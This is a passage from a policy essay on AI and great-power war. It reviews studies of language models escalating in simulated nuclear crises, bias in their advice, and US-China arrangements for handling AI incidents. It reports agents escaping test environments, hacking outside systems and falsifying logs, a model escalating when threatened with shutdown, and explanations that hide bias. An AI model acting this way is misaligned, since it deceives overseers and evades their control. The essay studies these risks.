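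If the rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the same 35% would leave the risk far above 10%, and the promise would have to be almost completely convincing. Patell and Guest therefore consider restraint practical under realistic uncertainty but very difficult if the rival is certain. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever, because rivals may expect to catch up.

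Their argument makes sense as a reason to start early, but the protection could vanish quickly. A breakthrough might remove the rival's first two doubts within months, which would raise the risk in the example from 8.75% to 35% even if American intentions stayed the same. The measures would then have to work in the conditions where Patell and Guest find them weakest.

### What if a government overrates its lead?

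AI could also make the leading government overconfident. A government cannot count AI capability the way Khrushchev could count his missiles. It may know how its models score on tests without knowing how much they would help in a war.

Better models produce a military advantage only if four steps succeed. Engineers must turn the models into useful weapons, factories must make those weapons, soldiers must learn to use them, and the weapons must still work once the enemy adapts. If each step has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 24%. A government that put each chance at 90% would put the overall chance at 66%. Modest overconfidence about each step could therefore lead a government to greatly overestimate its chance of gaining an advantage.

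Fearon's objection to a perfect first strike applies here too. Great powers fight each other so rarely that nobody has the data to check a forecast of how a war between them would go, whether a general or a computer made it. A leader might trust an AI system's estimate because the system had been right about other things, but that record would be little evidence that it could predict how such a war would go.

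An overconfident leader would probably begin by making larger demands over trade or territory, or by becoming more willing to intervene over Taiwan, rather than by attacking a nuclear-armed rival. If the rival thought the lead was worth less than the leader did, there might be no bargain that both preferred to war.

AI could also reduce confidence. Fearon expects it to make cyberattacks on military systems more effective, so a commander could never be sure that an enemy had not tampered with the communications needed for a complicated operation. He suggests that if both sides had this worry, they might be slightly less willing to start a war.

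Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would reduce the danger. According to the editors' introduction to the collection, Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else can do. In her view, a faster and more open race could shorten that period and give governments a common view of the risks. Brundage thinks speed itself causes companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's solution depends on openness, but competitors in a close race usually have good reasons for secrecy. A faster race could therefore leave governments just as uncertain, with less time to respond.

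### How quickly does technology become power?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain on their rivals more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through the whole economy than by inventing them first or dominating a new industry. In his account, the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained many more engineers who could apply new machinery across industries. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which made wider use of computers.

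Katzke and Futerman accept that this pattern would weaken the case for both racing and attacking. They cite work by Ding and Allan Dafoe on the slow spread of such technologies, and conclude that if AI spread the same way, other states could stay competitive without leading. Mueller also suggests that China might follow closely behind the United States, copy its discoveries and use them more effectively. Sabotaging American laboratories would then hurt China by destroying research it hoped to acquire.

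Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think changes in people and organisations will determine the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. This matters for war because a strategist cannot check a plan for defeating a great power the way a mathematician can check a proof.

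Fearon's example of drone swarms shows where the delay comes from. AI might design an excellent new swarm, but a country would still have to build factories, agree on who pays for them and reorganise its forces around the new weapon. These decisions involve people with different interests and information. A government that is better at making them could gain more from AI than the country that invented the design. Jackson therefore wants resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026).

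The diffusion argument has limits. People had to learn to use earlier technologies such as electricity, but AI agents might take over part of that work. Some uses of AI also need little diffusion. A small team could use a powerful model to break into an enemy's networks without waiting for the rest of the economy to change. A slow shift can also be dangerous, as Krainin's model of preventive war showed.

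Several kinds of evidence would help show how fast AI shifts power. If the leading models' advantage grew from a few months to several years as AI took over more of the research, that would support the view that small advantages compound, whereas followers continuing to catch up within months would support Ding. Productivity data and military exercises would show how long new models take to change what countries can produce and what armies can do. Better tests of AI on open-ended planning would help show whether the gap that Kapoor and his co-authors describe is closing.

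A reliable method of tracking submarines or mobile launchers would weaken Fearon's case about nuclear deterrence, especially if it worked against decoys and defenders were slow to respond. High benchmark scores would not, because his argument does not assume that AI models have limited abilities.

None of this evidence would show what leaders believe, and their beliefs may matter sooner. Spending on spare data centres, new ways to protect nuclear weapons, or plans for sabotage would suggest that a government took the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously. But these preparations would be ambiguous, because governments also protect data centres against ordinary spies and replace old missiles for other reasons.

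## How do AI models behave as leaders or advisers in a simulated crisis?

AI models often escalate in simulated crises, but how far they go depends heavily on the goals and rules that researchers give them. Some researchers have put models in charge of imaginary states, while others have asked them only for recommendations, which is closer to how a government would probably use them. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring such models for analysis, so a leader's view of the country's strength may come to depend partly on a model's output.

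### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear-armed states. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. State Alpha had more nuclear weapons, while State Beta had a larger army. The two leaders closely resembled Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Alpha's briefing described Beta's leader as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk.

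At the start of each turn, the model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's choice until the next turn.

The models chose from 30 described actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. A limited nuclear strike scored 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and strategic nuclear war 1,000.

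| Model | Games in which it reached 450 | Games in which it reached 850 | Games in which it reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached a score of 450, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, in 95% of the games. The 95% figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because two of the actions that score above 450 are threats. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

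Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight actions that made concessions, even when it was losing. The models also never told their opponents that an accidental escalation was unintended, although Payne's instructions prompted them to consider this option.

Misplaced confidence decided some games. In one with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. States in the general wars Lebow studied made a similar mistake when they misjudged how others would respond.

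### Did the rising side take more risks?

Two of Payne's seven scenarios describe a power transition, with State A rising in one and State B in the other. Payne reports strong support for the idea that rising powers take risks, and finds that the models reasoned about windows of opportunity closing in every power-transition game.

The evidence for the first claim is that "aggressors" escalated faster. But Payne made State A the aggressor in every game, including those in which it was the declining power, so the result compares attackers with defenders rather than rising powers with declining ones. It also comes from at most six games, because only nine had no deadline and at least three of those used a different scenario.

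The prompts probably produced much of the models' reasoning about closing windows of opportunity. In them, Payne told the rising side that this was its moment to challenge the established order and that failure would confirm its subordination, and told the declining side that looking weak would speed its decline. Claude, playing the rising power, wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", but those words do not appear in the scenarios printed in Payne's appendix. They may come from separate instructions to the aggressor, which Claude mentioned alongside the same words in another turn, or Claude may have made them up. If the instructions did include them, the models were partly repeating what Payne had told them.

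Claude made one of the clearest preventive arguments while playing a declining power that was also the aggressor, writing that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further". The bargaining model predicts this motive. But the AI models' training data probably include a lot of writing about power transitions, so a model could reproduce the argument whether or not a leader in that position would think of it. A better test would randomly assign which side was rising and which was the aggressor, and would describe the balance of power without stating the consequences of waiting.

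### What makes the models escalate?

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a lead of five points won the game. Unlike states in the bargaining model, the two sides could save nothing by settling, because one side's gain was the other's loss and they had no way to agree on a division. A model that conceded could only lose territory, yet Payne calls the models' refusal to concede puzzling and somewhat alarming.

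In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States describe a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. The game did not set the players' goals or limit them to a menu of actions. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war and staged no demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told the stronger state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

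In that game, an ambitious goal emboldened the models, but extra strength did not. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say which differences from Payne's design mattered. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat Payne's 95% figure as a fixed property of language models.

Deadlines also matter. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline but won six of eight with one, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. The deadline scenarios were also more frightening, with an imminent nuclear attack in one and the overthrow of the government in another, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

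In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) changed one condition of a game at a time. In each round, the players chose whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the other held back, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Four models played 80 games of each version.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
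| Two players who did not know how long the game would last | 65% |
| The same, with three players | 81% |
| Two players who knew there would be ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could send each other messages | 42.5% |

Game theory predicts that players who know which round is last will expect each other to attack in it, because they have no future cooperation left to protect. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. GPT-5.2's change under Payne's deadlines may therefore have been partly a response to knowing when the game would end. In Chupilkin's game, messages reduced the number of wars by about a third even though they were not binding.

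The models' training may also make them more likely to use force. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. The explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the restraint in League and Dawson's first two games, since the models in those games presumably learned from similar texts.

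### Earlier and later tests

Before Payne's tournament, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had tested five models and found that all of them tended to escalate (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). The models fell into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. However, peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

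Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and his colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario easily changed their choices. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, however, made no significant difference. This is a serious weakness for anyone using models to study how confident and cautious leaders differ.

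In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested more directly whether a belief in victory makes a model more willing to fight. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 640 versions of a decision about whether to invade another country, and ran each 100 times. Its answers, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade), averaged 35. Raising the chance of a quick victory from 30% or less to at least 70% added about 23 points, and strong support at home added about 26. Heavy casualties or economic damage lowered the score by much less. A closing window of opportunity had a significant effect in only two of the five scenarios.

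These results fit Blainey's emphasis on optimism better than the argument about peaking powers. But the more capable models Chupilkin tested gave the closing window more weight, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became less willing to invade as the odds improved. The models also could not misjudge an opponent, because Chupilkin told them their chances.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that even Payne did not use the companies' top-tier versions. Fitoussi's *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (November 2026), published on a personal website, reports small tests of newer versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. After a minor naval incident, all five always chose a diplomatic protest over a response that carried a 10% risk of war. When Fitoussi added to the scenario that parliament would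 shut the AI down if it de-escalated again, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the others almost never did. As in League and Dawson's game, changing what the model stood to gain or lose mattered more than the crisis itself.

### Can a model stand in for a government?

Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would fight a war. A human wargame is useful largely because its players bring professional experience and institutional habits, and can explain their decisions afterwards.

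Models can also generate explanations for their choices, and Payne collected about 780,000 words of their reasoning, but these explanations may not give the real causes. In another of Fitoussi's tests, the model could save 1,000 of its own civilians only with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Its explanation each time was a moral argument that didn't mention nationality. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

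League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely but doesn't remove any bias it has. Researchers need something outside the model to compare it with, and nobody has data on leaders who fought a war between nuclear powers to the end. Other simulations have produced milder results than Payne's. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the models usually limited their nuclear strikes, and their wars most often ended in stalemate or bargaining.

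Simulations can still show how a particular model reacts when researchers change its goal, its deadline or the strength of its state, and they can suggest ideas to test on people. They cannot show how likely a real government is to escalate, or whether feeling strong would make its leaders bolder. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin thinks the proper use of such games today is to look for faults in models that might influence decisions.

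### Models as advisers

Even if people keep control of nuclear weapons, AI models may shape the options those people consider. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Across the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

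Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts games instead of choices. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include at least one strike. The rules may explain the rest of the gap, since Jensen and colleagues gave their models no opponent to beat and no territory to win.

A model gave inconsistent advice when Jensen and colleagues asked it each escalation question five times. It gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officials who asked only once would not see this inconsistency, and they could also keep asking until they got the answer they preferred.

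Advice also varied by country. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But doctrine does not explain Fitoussi's result well. When he swapped the names of the two countries in an otherwise identical scenario, Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China.

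Neither study tested how the advice affected the person receiving it. Experiments on other subjects suggest that agreeable answers can make people more confident. Myra Cheng and her colleagues reported in 2025 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers higher and trusted them more. A leader who already favours a hard line could react the same way, and might choose whichever model recommends one.

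People can also trust AI too much. In 2024 the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some with help from an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore help officials, though a short course could teach them just enough to over-rely on AI.

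AI can also correct mistaken beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and his colleagues, conversations with a model that argued against a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. Philipp Schoenegger and his colleagues found that AI assistants made people's forecasts about a quarter more accurate, even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident. But the participants in both studies were members of the public with little at stake. To get closer to real decisions, researchers could give AI advice to players like those in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, who had at least ten years of national security experience, and record the players' estimates of success before and after.

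Whether AI advisers correct or flatter governments could decide whether a deal is possible. Suppose two governments with even odds each believe they have a 60% chance of winning, and war would cost each 0.05 of what is at stake. Their estimates add up to 1.20, and by the earlier formula no deal is possible above 1.10. If honest advice moved each estimate halfway towards the truth, the total would fall to 1.10, just low enough for a deal. If flattery raised each estimate to 65%, the total would be 1.30, and war would have to cost three times as much for a deal to be possible. Even honest models might not bring the estimates together, because each government would give its own model secrets it would never show its rival.

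## How can the United States and China keep an AI incident from escalating?

If an AI agent from one country breaks into the other's computers, the victim has to decide whether it is facing an attack, a crime or a malfunction. The right response depends on the answer, but the first signs of all three may look the same. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to judge whether the other government was responsible, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

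AI agents have already broken into outside systems during tests. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Reuters wrote in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

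These cases carried little risk of war because the known victims were companies or friendly governments. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure.

### Telling an accident from an attack

The falsified logs make this harder. AI agents can conceal what they did without anyone having ordered it, but investigators usually treat concealment as a sign of intent, because faulty conventional software doesn't hide evidence.

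Suppose Chinese investigators detect an intrusion from American servers. They initially put the chance of an attack by the US government at 30%, a crime at 30% and a malfunction at 40%. They then discover falsified logs, which they would expect in 80% of attacks and 80% of crimes. The table shows how their conclusion depends on how often they think a malfunctioning system would falsify its logs.

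| Explanation | Before finding the false logs | If malfunctions rarely produce them (2%) | If malfunctions often produce them (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government attack | 30% | 49% | 35% |
| Crime | 30% | 49% | 35% |
| Malfunction | 40% | 2% | 29% |

Investigators who relied on their experience with ordinary software would almost rule out a malfunction, so they would probably dismiss a truthful explanation from Washington. But if investigators accept that agents can escape by accident, real attackers can use that as an excuse. The more often such accidents happen, the more easily a government can pass off its own spying as one.

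### How a crisis might unfold

Imagine that an American company is testing AI agents that run on a new model while China holds military exercises near Taiwan. Some of the agents escape and enter the network of a Chinese electricity company, and part of a coastal city loses power. Chinese engineers trace the intruder to American servers and see that it has altered the logs.

China could isolate the network and ask Washington what is happening. Its leaders may be reluctant to wait for an answer if they believe the United States is preparing to intervene over Taiwan. If they do ask, the American official who answers may know nothing about the agents, because the company has not noticed the escape or has not reported it. The safest reply would be that the US government did not order the intrusion and is checking whether an American company was involved. An official who is confident that American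 labs control their models may deny any American role. When that turns out to be false, China will have good reason to doubt Washington's later statements.

A few hours later the company recognises its agents. The United States could now give China the agents' records and help remove them from its systems. But the records would show how the agents broke in, which US officials may want to keep secret for military or commercial reasons. If those officials think China is too weak to retaliate, they will see little reason to share the records.

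China's leaders then have to decide whether to respond while the agents are still active. If they remember that the United States eased its pressure after China restricted rare earths in 2025, they may expect it to back down again. They order a cyberattack on the company's data centre, which they regard as proportionate. Americans who have not accepted that the agents caused the blackout see an unprovoked attack on their country's lead in AI and demand a stronger response.

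Nobody in this example wants a war, but confidence makes escalation harder to avoid because confident leaders see no need to wait, admit a mistake or share evidence. Fear would also be dangerous, since frightened leaders would be quicker to assume an attack.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Before Xi's September visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called these talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The two governments had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva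 in May 2024, but no regular talks followed.

The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It said the dialogue's next exchange would take place by November. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the same two commitments but refers to "AI" throughout. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

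China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. The difference in wording is harmless as long as both governments use their terms for all AI. It could cause trouble if American officials later applied "super intelligence" only to the most advanced models, because a less capable agent can still break into a power company.

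War on the Rocks treats the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. The agreement has no provisions for enforcement or verification and does not restrict what either country can build, which probably made it easier to accept. Trump said after the summit that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Confidence in that lead may make him freer to talk, but it also limits what he is willing to share. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

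Because the AI dialogue is linked to the trade talks, Bessent and He, who already meet regularly, can take up problems without arranging a special summit. But a fight over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue when the two countries especially needed it. After an intrusion into a military network, officials in the AI channel and the separate military channel could also each leave the response to the other.

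### What happened in November?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no public account of a separate dialogue session seems to have appeared by early December. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working.

On 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its official account of the meeting, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough.

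Bessent announced a more specific result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

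Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, first referring to "any military decisions" and later saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the second probably would not. Neither clearly covers an automated response to a cyberattack, which could make an AI incident worse. An oral agreement with an uncertain scope can still guide the leaders who made it, but it is little help to a duty officer.

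### What remains undefined

The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Two of VOA's experts suggest very different thresholds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's two cases would probably fall below Chan's threshold, but both would have met Triolo's if the victims had been Chinese.

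A low threshold for reporting would be better, at least at first. Reporting small failures would be embarrassing, but it would give the staff practice. If the channel carried only serious incidents, and these happened once every two years on average, more than a third of officials on two-year postings would never handle one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis begins.

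It is also unclear who would answer. Triolo says both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks communication should quickly reach the two leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. These proposals are compatible, but the technical staff would need permission to send a first message without political approval. That would be a large concession in China, where officials rarely speak for the government in a crisis until the leadership has decided what to say.

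The least developed part is what should happen after an alert, and EconoTimes found no public commitments from either side on this. The two governments could agree that the country an agent came from must say within a few hours whether it ordered the operation, and then try to stop the agent. A promise not to retaliate during that time would be more valuable, but a government whose power grid was failing might not keep it.

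### The record of crisis hotlines

The Moscow–Washington hotline, the usual model, was set up because communication had been too slow. During the Cuban missile crisis, important messages took many hours to transmit, translate and deliver. Partly to save time, Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles. The two governments opened a direct line in 1963, using teleprinters so that leaders would have a written text and time to think.

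The line helped during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that US aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer. The line made both governments' intentions clearer, even when those intentions were hostile.

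Fast communication also does not make an explanation believable. When President Jimmy Carter used the line to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet forces in. Carter publicly called the answer false. Johnson's message had been easier to believe because the Soviet navy could watch where the aircraft went. If a company's AI agents escaped, the other government would have no such way to observe the company's intentions.

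Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses another model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. She thinks Trump and Xi could follow it if they avoid its limitations. The centres handle routine notifications around the clock, including more than 25,000 under the New START arms treaty, so staff know the equipment works and what a normal message looks like. But arms treaties specified exactly what to report, and no such treaty exists for AI.

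The centres have a less encouraging record with cyberattacks. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for serious cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny responsibility.

China and the United States have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take a call from President Bill Clinton, who wanted to apologise.

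On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. American diplomats needed about 12 hours to get a meeting with a senior Chinese official. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance. The two governments settled the matter despite poor communication, but they had time to negotiate because the plane was on the ground and the crew were safe. An AI agent inside an electricity network would keep causing damage while they negotiated.

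In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart soon afterwards, but China refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon, but some later thought that winds had pushed it off its planned route, so it may have been spying equipment that crossed the country by accident. An escaped AI agent built for military use could be just as hard to explain, because the victim might see the agent's purpose as hostile even if nobody had ordered the intrusion.

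### Why would a government refuse to answer?

China may refuse contact to gain leverage. Americans who fear that a crisis will get out of control may worry more if China doesn't respond, and may offer something in return for a reply. Chinese officers have also long objected that crisis lines benefit the side that sends ships and aircraft close to the other's coast. On this view, a reliable line would make American patrols safer for the United States and so encourage more of them. China suspended several military talks that the United States valued in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Most resumed only after President Biden met Xi in November 2023.

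Chinese officials may have stayed silent for leverage, but they may also have lacked authorisation to speak or still been trying to find out what had happened. In 2001 they also had to rely on their own military's account, which blamed the American pilot. Better procedures could reduce delays from these causes but would not change a deliberate refusal to talk.

Withholding contact is harder to justify for AI incidents than for patrols. The United States patrolled near China, but China rarely had similar patrols near California to explain. Either country's AI agents could escape, though, so each government may one day need the other to believe its explanation. Silence can also make a government look guilty. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 35% chance that China ordered an intrusion, and calls Beijing about it. If guilty governments ignore half of such calls and innocent ones ignore a fifth,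 an unanswered call should raise Washington's estimate to 57%.

If China ignored 80% of calls whether it was guilty or innocent, Washington would learn nothing from its silence, and the chance that China was guilty would stay at 35%. China would avoid looking more guilty but would give up an easy way to look innocent. A government confident that it can withstand American retaliation may accept this trade-off. Routine technical alerts could make refusal less attractive, because ignoring a daily message is a weaker political gesture than ignoring a call from the defence secretary.

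### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to follow. The statement was therefore a real change in China's public position, though probably an easy one, since there is no sign that either government wanted a machine to decide on its own to start a nuclear war.

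The statement covers the decision but not the information that leads to it. An AI system could misread satellite data, recommend a response or exaggerate the chance that an attack has begun, and a president would still formally make the choice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. A leader who has five minutes to decide and a confident recommendation from a machine may have little control in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, has a similar worry about commanders relying on AI under wartime pressure, and adds that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

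The statement also would not apply to an AI agent that got into a nuclear command network without trying to launch anything. Security experts from the two countries have proposed putting nuclear systems off limits to AI and requiring human control of consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. An off-limits rule would give the victim a clear standard to cite. It would not stop an escaped agent, although governments could require companies to build the rule into their tests and safeguards. It would also be hard to apply where a country uses the same communications for nuclear and conventional forces, because an agent that entered the systems of one could reach those of the other.

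Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Those talks could address the use of AI in early-warning systems, which the 2024 statement leaves open.

### Could the victim check an explanation?

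Exchanging methods for testing models could help prevent incidents, but those methods would have to include ways to contain the models during tests. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and the Australian service during exercises, so better testing before release would not have been enough without containment. Containment methods also seem safer to share than methods for finding dangerous abilities, which could show a rival how to use those abilities. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could slow even this.

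After an incident, the accused government can reassure the victim more by sharing evidence that a guilty government would probably withhold than by denying involvement. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 35% chance that the other government ordered the intrusion. If 95% of innocent governments and 80% of guilty ones would deny it, a denial lowers the victim's estimate only to 31%. If the accused government instead shares evidence that 70% of innocent governments but only 10% of guilty ones would share, the estimate falls to 7%.

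| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's activity records | Whether the agents' actions match what the victim saw | The company or its agents may have altered them |
| The instructions given to the agents | Whether anyone told them to attack this target | They may reveal military or commercial secrets |
| Working commands to stop the agents | Whether the other side is helping to end the intrusion | A guilty government could also stop an attack once caught |
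| An inspection by outside experts | Whether the records and the explanation are consistent | Both governments must trust the experts |

Companies could make their records harder to alter undetected by sending a digital fingerprint of them to an outside body every hour. A fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone edits even one character. The outside body would not see the records, but after an incident it could confirm that the company had not rewritten them. The method would fail if the agents falsified the records before the company took the fingerprint, as the agents at Hugging Face might have done. The company would need to record the agents' activity on a separate system they could not reach.
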